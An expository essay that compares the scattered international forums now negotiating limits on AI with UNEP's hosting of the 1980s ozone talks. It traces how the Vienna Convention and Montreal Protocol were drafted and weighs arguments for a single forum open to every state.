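# Where governments negotiate over AI, compared with the ozone talks hosted by the UN Environment Programme

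## Background: negotiating forums, binding limits and the forums now discussing AI

Governments now discuss limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in about a dozen forums, including AI summits, United Nations processes, conferences on military AI, a dialogue between the United States and China, and groups of countries that control the sale of advanced chips. In the 1980s, governments negotiated over damage to the ozone layer in one forum, under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and agreed on two treaties. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) notes that many people regard these as the most effective environmental treaties in the world. They are therefore an obvious standard of comparison for AI.

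The ozone talks concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic chemicals that industry used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, solvents and foam. CFCs do not burn and barely react with anything, so they can survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which catalyzes the destruction of ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

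In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their production and use of the five most common CFCs, then cut both by half before the end of the century. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined it. Both treaties now have 198 parties, including every member of the UN.

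### What a forum supplies

A forum is a standing body, conference series or set of meetings in which governments negotiate on a subject. It supplies the mandate, membership, host, decision rule and timetable that a negotiation needs.

A forum's mandate is the formal decision that sets what it may negotiate and what it must produce. UNEP had such a mandate from 1981, when it decided to draft a global framework convention on the ozone layer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's main civilian forum on AI, has a much looser one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set it up as a "platform to discuss international cooperation" and did not authorise anyone to draft a treaty. The forum's regular product is a summary written by two co-chairs.

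Diplomats argue over single verbs in a mandate because they know the wording matters. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of experts a mandate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

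Some forums, such as NATO and the African Union, write rules that bind only their own members, while others let non-members sign their agreements. Which officials a government sends also matters. At a US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.

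The host is the organisation that convenes the talks, prepares the drafts and supplies the staff. Whoever drafts the text has a good deal of influence. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) reports from an interview with a diplomat that the Dutch government prepared and negotiated the joint text for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023, before the delegates arrived. The Global Dialogue has no such staff of its own. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find secretariat support for it "within existing resources".

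A forum's decision rule sets how many participants must agree. The CCW decides by consensus, which means it adopts a text only if no participating state objects, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. At the November 2026 conference the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the conference did not adopt it, although a campaign group had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These figures come from Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Majority voting would have passed the mandate, but either country could still have refused to join the treaty once it was negotiated.

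The timetable is the easiest of the five to overlook. The CCW experts have 2027 and 2028 to finish their text. The Global Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, so it would have little time to negotiate a text line by line even if its mandate allowed it.

### Treaties, declarations and binding restraint

A treaty is a written agreement by which states take on duties under international law. Governments sign it and then ratify it, each by its own constitutional procedure, and it takes effect once enough have ratified it. This can take years. The Vienna Convention needed 20 ratifications and came into force in September 1988, three and a half years after its adoption.

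Governments can also divide the work between two treaties. A framework convention sets general duties, such as sharing research, and creates regular meetings of the parties. A protocol is a further treaty under the convention that sets specific limits. This arrangement lets countries join before they agree on the limits and gives them a place to keep negotiating, but they may never agree on a protocol.

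A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without any legal duty to keep it. The REAIM summits produce such texts. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the earlier REAIM documents. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 text, which broke no rule because the earlier ones had created no obligation. Declarations are still useful because governments can agree on them quickly and they can settle vocabulary that a later treaty adopts.

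*Binding restraint* is a narrower idea than a binding treaty. It means a legal duty on states able to build or use a technology to limit what they themselves do with it. An agreement has to pass three tests:

- **The legal test.** The duty is one of law, so that a state which ignores it is in breach.
- **The own-conduct test.** The duty limits what the parties themselves build or do.
- **The coverage test.** The duty applies to the states that lead in the technology.

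The Montreal Protocol passes all of these tests. It is a treaty, it made its parties cut their own production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and every country that makes those chemicals is now a party. The Vienna Convention is also a treaty and has the same parties, but it fails the own-conduct test because it sets no limits on production or use. For AI, the coverage test depends mainly on whether the United States and China join, because their companies build most of the leading models.

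A ban on sales to others fails the own-conduct test, as American chip policy shows. The United States requires a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule has legal force, and American companies lose some sales because of it, but it leaves American laboratories free to buy the best chips and train whatever models they like. Bessent said in the same interview that those laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

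He also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding would limit the two countries' own conduct, and they matter most for the coverage test. It fails on the opposite ground from the previous example, because it is not legally binding. Unless the governments put it into a treaty, it is a political commitment that either leader, or a successor, can drop.

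A sales ban can still support binding limits. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members did so because members were also cutting their own production. Non-members lost access to the trade but could regain it by accepting the same limits.

The three tests do not cover verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. A treaty can pass all three on paper and still fail because no one can detect cheating.

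### Security subjects and overlapping institutions

Several of the forums on AI belong to defence ministries, arms-control diplomats or export-control officials. The process that puts a subject under such officials is usually called *securitization*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with standing, usually a government, presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, measures that ordinary politics would not allow become acceptable, such as secrecy or setting aside normal procedure. Danger alone does not make something a security issue, and the theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

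Alarm alone is therefore not securitization. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 frightened many people, but the talks stayed with an environmental body. AI is a mixed case. Bessent presented it as a security matter when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But much of the diplomacy on AI takes place in economic and development bodies, where nobody talks about it that way.

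A *security-led forum* is one run by defence, arms-control, intelligence or export-control officials, or one whose subject is military advantage. Governments deliberately separated civilian from military AI when the UN General Assembly restricted both the Global Dialogue and its companion, a scientific panel of 40 experts, to the non-military domain. But a model that can write software for a hospital may also be able to plan an attack on a power grid, so it can fall under two sets of talks, each with different officials.

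Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a *regime complex*, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, with none in charge of the others. Trade in plants, climate change and now AI each have a regime complex.

### The forums now discussing AI

The table below covers the main forums that reach beyond a single region or alliance. Membership figures are approximate because several of the forums have no fixed members, only countries that endorse a given text. At REAIM's 2026 summit, for example, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day, Dawn reported. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still without the United States or China. Natorski gives the figures for the AI summits, the American declaration on military AI, the G7, the Council of Europe and the OECD, a group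 of mostly rich economies. The 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, appear in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

| Forum | Convenor | Approximate membership | Subject | Legal form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A different host government each time | 28 endorsers in 2023, over 60 in 2025 | Civilian | Political declaration |
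| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | Open to all UN members | Civilian only | Co-chairs' summary |
| CCW expert group on autonomous weapons | The parties to the CCW | 128 parties | Security | An "instrument", legal form still open |
| REAIM summits | Host government (Spain in 2026) | 85 attending, 45 endorsers in 2026 | Security | Political declaration |
| Political Declaration on military AI | United States | 58 endorsers at the end of 2024 | Security | Political declaration |
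| US-China AI dialogue | The two governments | 2 | Mixed | Exchange of views, channel for incidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 founding members | Civilian | Founding agreement |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 | 54 states and the EU in its Friends Group | Civilian | Voluntary principles and code of conduct |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | OECD | 47 adherents | Civilian | Non-binding recommendation |
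| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states as drafters | Civilian | Treaty (framework convention) |
| Export-control coalition on chips | United States | A few supplier states, such as Japan and the Netherlands | Security | National export rules |

The US-China dialogue is hard to classify because its reported activities could serve civilian safety or military stability equally well. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two presidents agreed on it in September 2026 and that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentions an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*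 (2026) adds that the two sides are to share testing methods.

Only the Council of Europe has produced a treaty with general duties on how states govern AI, and China did not help draft it. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization sets up an institution for cooperation, and the United States was not among the 29 signatories. No forum in the table has yet produced an agreement that passes all three of the legal, own-conduct and coverage tests.

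### The question in dispute

The dispute is over where governments should negotiate limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and whether forums this scattered, several of them security-led, can produce binding restraint. One group wants a single forum open to every state, most likely under the UN, arguing that rules for a technology that affects everyone need everyone's consent. A second would keep many forums and divide the work among them. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, favouring connecting the existing institutions over consolidating them. A third group would start with military talks and with Washington and Beijing, where it sees the gravest dangers and the fewest necessary parties, and bring in other countries later. A fourth would rely on coalitions of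 the countries that supply advanced chips, since training a frontier model requires large numbers of them.

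## How the UN Environment Programme hosted the ozone negotiations

UNEP grew out of the 1972 UN conference on the environment in Stockholm. Its Governing Council of 58 states decided what UNEP should work on. Its Executive Director ran the staff, called the meetings and circulated the drafts. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist, held that post from 1975 to 1992. Governments set the task, but Tolba had some freedom in how he carried it out, and he used more of that freedom as the ozone talks went on.

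### The mandates, 1977 to 1985

The Governing Council began with research. On 25 May 1977, in decision 84 C (V), it set up the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, where experts from governments, international agencies and industry pooled their findings. The Council also urged support for a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. The Plan covered monitoring ozone, studying the effects of its loss and finding ways to assess the costs of controls, but it set no limits on CFCs.

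UNEP has published two dates for the Plan. Its *Vienna Convention at 40* gives 1976, while its *Action on Ozone* (2000) reports that experts from 32 countries adopted the Plan in Washington in March 1977. The later date is almost certainly right, because it fits the Council's decision in May 1977 and Tolba later referred to "the Washington meeting in 1977".

In decision 8/7 B of 29 April 1980, UNEP's Governing Council recommended that governments significantly cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, and stop adding capacity to make them. The recommendation was not binding. On 26 May 1981, in decision 9/13 B, the Council created a working group of legal and technical experts to draft a global framework convention. It returned to the subject each May from 1982 to 1984, and in 1984 it asked for a final session of the group and a diplomatic conference in 1985. UNEP's *Final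 Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) reproduces these decisions.

Decision 13/18 of 23 May 1985 gave UNEP the mandate for a protocol and called for a draft in 1987. The decisions required UNEP to hold meetings and produce a text by a certain date, which is more than the UN General Assembly has asked of the Global Dialogue on AI. They did not require any country to reduce its use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

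### The working group on a convention

The working group held four sessions between January 1982 and January 1985. Three of them had two parts, so delegates met seven times, in Stockholm, Geneva and Vienna. Experts from 50 states came to at least one session. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France came to all four, while Kenya, Nepal and Zaire each came to one. China and India did not attend. Eight governments, all from industrialised countries, helped to pay for the sessions or lent rooms for them.

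W.J. Kakebeeke of the Netherlands chaired the later sessions, with V. Zakharov of the Soviet Union as vice-chairman. The European federations of chemical and aerosol manufacturers and the International Chamber of Commerce sent observers. Tolba said he was pleased that they came regularly, because he thought any future action would need industry's cooperation.

Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft convention to the opening session in Stockholm. UNEP then issued a new version for most meetings, with commentary and summaries of governments' written comments. It also circulated papers on the likely cost of a secretariat, on technology transfer and on how to attach technical annexes or protocols. By January 1985 the negotiating group was on its sixth reading of the convention.

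Kakebeeke ruled that the diplomatic conference should receive clean texts. Where the experts disagreed, the draft would follow the majority's view and the report would record the minority's reservations. One expert, who thought the article on settling disputes might prove unworkable, warned that his government might reopen the question at the conference, but he did not block the article. This procedure was much easier to work with than the CCW's consensus rule, and it carried little risk for governments because the draft was not binding.

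A Cold War dispute reached the working group in January 1985, when the Soviet expert protested that the West German delegation included an official of the Federal Environmental Agency, whose offices in West Berlin the Soviet government regarded as illegal. West Germany replied by letter, as did the United States on behalf of itself, France and Britain. UNEP printed the letters in an appendix, and the experts went back to the draft. The Soviet delegation made the same complaint about the same official in December 1986, again by letter. The status of Berlin was a serious security matter, and in a forum with a different subject the dispute might have taken up the whole week.

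### Why the Vienna Convention set no limits

Scientists were less sure of the danger in the early 1980s than they had been a few years before. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. By 1983 UNEP's Coordinating Committee put the figure at 3 to 5%. Tolba told the working group in January 1985 that measurements had not yet shown a significant loss of total ozone attributable to human activity. The delegates were therefore arguing about whether to act on a forecast, and what action would help if the forecast was right.

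Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States wanted a protocol with controls at the same time as the convention. People called them the Toronto Group, after the city where they first met. Their proposal was a "multi-option" format, in which each country would choose one of four controls:

- cut its use of CFCs in aerosols to 20% of the peak level within four years, and later limit exports too;
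- ban all but essential uses in aerosols;
- cut aerosol use to 30% of the peak and also stop adding production capacity;
- cut its total use of CFCs by 20%.

Canada's expert described the options, an 80% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols or a limit on total CFC use, as approximately equivalent. That was true for a country that put about a quarter of its CFCs into aerosols, because cutting that quarter by 80% would reduce its total use by 20%. For a country that put half its CFCs into aerosols, the same aerosol cut would reduce total use by 40%, so it would have done better to choose the limit on total use.

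The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, proposed that no country add capacity to make CFC-11 or CFC-12, and that each cut its use of them in aerosols by at least 30% from the 1976 level.

The American expert objected to the cap on capacity. European factories could already make far more than they were making, so production could rise for years before it reached the cap, and the damage might by then be irreparable. Countries would then have to cut uses that were harder to replace than hair spray. A cap would also freeze market shares in favour of the countries that already had factories. He added that some models now predicted a sudden collapse of ozone once chlorine passed a critical level. Waiting for certainty was dangerous if the change could not be reversed, he argued, and cutting aerosols now would allow more time for research.

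The Community's expert replied that the multi-option format was little more than a ban on aerosols. He said total production could still rise indefinitely because the format did nothing about the growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, solvents and foam, whereas a cap would limit production for all uses. The European chemical federation supported him with model calculations in which the threat was distant even if CFC use grew considerably, and a ban on aerosols added little to the protection from a cap.

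Both criticisms were fair. The Europeans were worried about growth in other uses, and Tolba reported that these had risen by 36% since 1976 while aerosol use had fallen by 51%. UNEP's history of the talks supports the American complaint, because European capacity was so far above consumption that freezing it hardly limited emissions.

Domestic policy explains much of the disagreement. The United States had banned non-essential aerosol uses by 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway soon followed. The Community had agreed in 1980 to freeze its capacity and cut aerosol use by 30%. Each side was asking the other to adopt its own existing rules, and the American expert listed rewarding past action as a merit of his format.

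The working group could not choose between the two texts, so it sent both as alternatives to the diplomatic conference in Vienna, which could not choose either. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed on the convention without any controls, and 20 signed it at the time. They also passed a resolution that asked UNEP to convene talks on a protocol, for signature in 1987 if possible, and urged states to limit their emissions in the meantime. In his opening speech, *Facing a Distant Threat*, Tolba (1985) had offered UNEP as the place for further negotiations and promised money towards an interim secretariat.

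The resolution probably contributed more to limits on CFCs than any article of the convention. It kept the talks in the same forum and set a target date for them. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole.

### The protocol talks, 1986 to 1987

Before resuming negotiations, UNEP held a two-part workshop where experts could discuss controls without committing their governments. In the first part, they reviewed how much CFC the world made, what people used it for and which regulations already existed. The second part took place in Leesburg, in the United States, on 8–12 September 1986, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986). There, they compared possible control strategies against an agreed list of criteria. The Coordinating Committee also met three times in 1986 to update the science.

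Formal talks opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986 with experts from 25 states, chaired by the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) sets out the proposals. The United States wanted a freeze near current levels, followed by phased cuts that might reach 95%. Canada wanted a ceiling on world emissions, divided among countries 75% by national product and 25% by population. A country with 10% of the world's people and 2% of its product would get 4%. An expert from a developing country called this discriminatory. The European Community suggested limiting production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly to the 1986 level. This was a concession, since it had previously wanted to allow production 30% above current levels, according to the *International Herald Tribune*.

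The European Community was badly prepared. EU Monitor's *Authorization of the Commission to participate in the negotiations for a protocol* (1986) shows that the Commission did not ask for authority to take part until 20 November, eleven days before the session. The European Community (1986) circulated model articles in Geneva, warning that they did not necessarily represent its position. It then asked to move the next session from February to April, because its ministers would not discuss the matter until late March. Other delegations replied that everyone had known the February date since September 1985. Lang referred the question to Tolba, and the session took place in February.

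Delegates also argued over the mandate. Decision 13/18 mentioned only "fully halogenated" CFCs, which contain no hydrogen. This left out halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires, which destroy more ozone per kilogram than CFCs do. About half the delegates thought the decision limited them to the CFCs it mentioned, while the rest thought a protocol to protect the ozone layer could cover anything that damaged it. Lang proposed that they start with CFCs and settle the question of other substances by the final conference. When the objection came up again in April, Tolba offered to ask the Governing Council for a wider mandate. The final protocol covered halons.

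By the second session, in Vienna on 23–27 February 1987, the Community accepted an early freeze on production and said that some reduction might be a sensible precaution. It credited an informal note that Lang had written in Geneva in his personal capacity. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) describes four smaller groups on science, trade, control measures and developing countries, which took over most of the detailed work. It also notes that UNEP had spent much of the money it had set aside for the talks and had to ask governments to pay for a third session.

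After Vienna, Tolba worried that governments could use the apparent disagreement between European and American scientists as an excuse to do nothing. UNEP brought the main modelling groups together in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9–10 April and had each of them run the same nine scenarios. The groups got very similar results. They found that a true worldwide freeze would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050, and that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not be enough. Japan complained that it had not been invited, but the exercise was useful because it separated disagreement about the atmosphere, of which there was little, from disagreement about policy.

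Tolba came to the third session, in Geneva on 27–30 April, with his own plan to freeze production and use in 1990 and then cut production by 20% every two years, reaching zero by 2000. The Community said a single cut of 20% was the strictest step that most countries would accept. Lang had to leave on the second day, so Essam Hawas of Egypt took over the plenary. Tolba himself chaired the talks on control measures, which he held in private with a small group of heads of delegation. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session includes the article he wrote afterwards, which contained a freeze, a firm cut of 20% and a possible further cut of 30%.

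There were two versions of the further cut. One would take effect only if a majority of the parties voted for it, and the other would take effect unless two-thirds voted against it. The difference is large because parties to a treaty often fail to agree. A deadlock would have left CFC use at 80% of the 1986 level under the first version but brought it down to 50% under the second, which the final protocol used.

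Tolba held further consultations in Brussels on 29–30 June, and lawyers met in The Hague in early July to tidy up the text. They added a footnote to UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) stating that all the figures in the article on controls "were inserted by the Executive Director after his informal consultations". These figures included the cut to 50%. Tolba had therefore put most of the numbers that determined the treaty's strictness into the draft before the final conference opened. He could not impose them, because any government could have reopened them in Montreal. The lawyers had also left several other points in square brackets, including halons and the terms for developing countries.

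Delegates met in Montreal from 8 September to settle these points, and the conference itself ran from 14 to 16 September. Fifty-five states and the Community took part. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists Lang as president and Tolba as secretary-general. The observers included Greenpeace, DuPont's Canadian company and the United States Air Force. Military users therefore had some interest in the outcome, but military officials did not run the talks.

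The conference adopted the protocol on its last day. The Soviet delegate remarked that delegates had written some of its provisions in the last few days and that their legal basis still needed attention. UNEP's history says that 46 countries signed at once, but this must include later signatures, because a British minister told Parliament the next month that the Community, most of its twelve members and about 16 other countries had signed that day (Hansard, 1987, written answer).

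### How much happened outside the plenary

Some governments discussed CFCs elsewhere before UNEP had a mandate to draft a treaty. Developed countries met on CFC regulation in 1978, and in 1980 seven of them and the European Community called for a convention. UNEP's Governing Council ordered that one be drafted in 1981.

The Toronto Group agreed on joint proposals outside the UNEP sessions, so Canada's expert could introduce one text for all six countries. The Community's members had to reach a common position in their own Council of Ministers. This was often the harder negotiation, because some members had large CFC producers to protect and others wanted deeper cuts. In April 1987 the West German delegate supported severe worldwide restrictions while the Community's representative was explaining why a 20% cut was the limit. The Nordic environment ministers met in Helsinki during the Vienna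 session and asked their officials to examine whether their countries could cut CFC use by 25% before 1991. American diplomats also lobbied other governments directly, as Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

UNEP provided a forum where governments had to negotiate all of these positions on a known date and over one draft. When the Community made a concession in Brussels, it appeared in the next version of the same article. No rival forum had its own draft for an unhappy government to turn to.

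The small meetings put developing countries at a disadvantage. At the end of the April session, Colombia's representative complained that there had been no Spanish translation of the working papers and sometimes no interpretation, and he accepted the report only with reservations. Ghana's representative pointed out that few developing countries were present, and Venezuela's thought the session had not dealt properly with their situation. Tolba promised better translation and more help with attendance, but also asked developing countries to respond to his invitations. China came to Montreal without having attended any of the drafting sessions, and India sent only observers. Both joined the protocol only after 1990, when its parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries cover the cost of complying.

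### The limits in the Montreal Protocol

The protocol covers five CFCs and three halons. It limits each country's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The Community had wanted to control production alone, arguing that chemicals that are never made cannot be emitted and that a few factories are easier to monitor than millions of users. Other countries feared that producers would then keep their shrinking output for themselves and leave importers short, so the negotiators compromised by controlling both.

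The limits apply to a weighted total for each group of chemicals. A country multiplies the quantity of each chemical by its *ozone-depleting potential*, which measures the harm a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, and adds up the results to get its calculated level. The potential is 1.0 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113, so a country that uses 100 tonnes of each has a calculated level of 180 tonnes. To reach 90 tonnes, it can cut whichever chemical is cheaper to replace.

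| Start of period | Limit for CFCs, as a share of the 1986 level | Extra production allowed, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 10% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 10% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 15% |

Producers could use the extra allowance to supply developing countries, or to take over output from a factory that had closed in another country. Halons faced only a freeze, starting in 1992. The final step for CFCs would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, voted to stop it. One clause let countries count factories they were already building, if national legislation had provided for them before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants.

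Article 5 let a developing country delay each of these steps by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Its consumption could grow in the meantime, but not above that level. When the delay ended, the country would measure its cuts against its average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The July draft had left open whether the delay should be five years or ten. Argentina's delegate had argued throughout that industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80% of the pollution and should carry most of the burden.

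Article 4 restricted trade with countries that had not joined the protocol (non-parties), to keep CFC production from moving there. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Restrictions on products containing them, such as refrigerators, were to follow. From 1993, an industrialised country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties when calculating its own consumption, so each tonne it sold them left a tonne less for use at home. From the same date, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties at all.

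In February 1987, the trade group asked whether restricting trade with non-parties was compatible with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then the main treaty on world trade. The group provisionally concluded that it was, because the GATT allows exceptions to protect human, animal or plant life if they are not arbitrary. Several experts thought it safest to exempt any non-party that could prove it was keeping to the same limits, and the protocol includes such an exemption.

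The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if two conditions had been met by then. The first was ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The second was that the Vienna Convention had received the 20 ratifications it required. If the conditions were met after that date, the protocol would take effect 90 days later.

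Suppose the world used 900 million kilograms of the controlled substances in 1986, after weighting. (This is realistic, since the figures scientists gave the April session work out to about 908 million for the 1985 output of the three main CFCs.) Two-thirds of that is 600 million. If eleven countries ratify, one using 250 million kilograms and the other ten using 30 million each, there are enough ratifications, but the countries' total use is only 550 million, so the protocol cannot take effect. If a twelfth country that uses 60 million joins them, the total rises to 610 million and both conditions are met.

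Three countries that together used 610 million would meet the required share, but eight more countries of any size would still have to join. A country or bloc that used more than 300 million could stop the protocol from entering into force by not joining, however many others did.

The working group's draft of January 1985 had required only nine ratifications. Nine countries that used hardly any CFCs could have brought that version into force without binding any of the main producers. Under the 1987 rule, a government could ratify without fear of cutting its industry while most of its competitors carried on. The rule also created a risk that the protocol would never take effect, but enough countries ratified in time for it to do so on 1 January 1989. The United Nations' *Protection of the ozone layer* (1989) records that thirty-one countries and the Community attended the first meeting of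 the parties in Helsinki that May.

The parties must review the controls at least every four years, after panels of experts have assessed the evidence. They can then tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers, a change known as an adjustment. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can leave the protocol, but it must have been under the limits for four years and give a year's notice.

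Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used this slower route in 1990 for methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, and much later for HFCs, which industry had adopted in place of CFCs.

At the same 1990 London meeting, the parties used an adjustment to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the original CFCs by 2000. They adopted the adjustment on 29 June. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), it took effect a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991.

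## The case for one forum open to every state

One argument for a universal forum is that the existing forums leave out many countries. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), compared seven AI agreements and declarations from outside the UN, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the first AI summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

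Supporters of a UN forum think it is unfair to leave some countries out of writing the rules for AI. They also think it is impractical, because those countries then have little reason to keep the rules.

### Legitimacy

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that a few countries and companies hold most AI capability, while the consequences cross every border. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have none. Camelli and de Mooij argue that rules written by small clubs will reflect the interests of the few who build the technology. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can agree on technical standards faster.

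The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that usually speaks together with China, called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI in its statement to the Global Dialogue in July 2026 (Group of 77, 2026). The foreign ministers of the BRICS countries had asked for AI governance under the UN in September 2025 (SAnews, *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*, 2025). Civil society groups from developing countries denounced the emerging AI order as illegitimate (Lean, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, 2026).

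In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, the bloc's former negotiator on AI, explains this insistence by comparing AI with international tax and debt. The OECD wrote the current rules on taxing multinational companies. Many developing countries think those rules give them too small a share, and they are now negotiating a separate tax convention at the UN. Indebted countries are likewise setting up a borrowers' platform because creditors dominate the system for handling debt. Changing such arrangements later is slow and painful, so these governments want to be present when the first rules on AI are written.

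This is a good argument for rules that every government has to carry out, such as those on AI in courts or schools. It is weaker for limits on frontier AI, because a country like Lesotho has no frontier laboratory to restrain, and its consent would not change what American or Chinese laboratories do.

Supporters of a forum open to every state can argue that limits on a few AI producers would still need help from other countries, which could host data centres, buy the products and police the trade. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties was effective because so much of the world had joined the treaty.

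### The risk of havens

A country that stays outside an agreement can become a haven for the activity the agreement limits. To escape the Montreal Protocol, a CFC producer would have had to build a factory abroad and ship its output. An AI company could rent computing power in another country and use it remotely. It could then copy the trained model anywhere, so a single haven might be enough to undermine an agreement.

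*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. If the United States and China agreed to halve their capacity, the other countries' share would rise to 18% without their building anything. If those countries then doubled their own capacity, their share would reach 31%. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about 90% of this computing power at first, but that share would fall as other countries built more.

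Weaker forms of the problem already exist. Oweke notes that more than eighty countries are working on AI strategies or legislation, with approaches so different that companies deploying AI across borders may escape clear responsibility for harm. Camelli and de Mooij worry that countries will compete for investment by relaxing their rules.

Any state can attend a universal forum's talks and then decline to sign, so the forum alone does not remove havens. The ozone treaties addressed this problem with trade restrictions and, later, funding. An open forum makes such restrictions easier to defend, because trade law forbids arbitrary ones and it is hard to call a restriction arbitrary when the country it affects could have joined on the same terms as everyone else.

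### Shared scientific findings

Governments that distrust one another's experts may accept findings from a panel they appointed together. UNEP's meeting of atmospheric modellers in 1987 helped settle the science of ozone, and the UN panel on AI could in principle help settle what frontier models can do and how well anyone can control them.

The UN General Assembly wrote the panel's rules to counter distrust. The panel's 40 members serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

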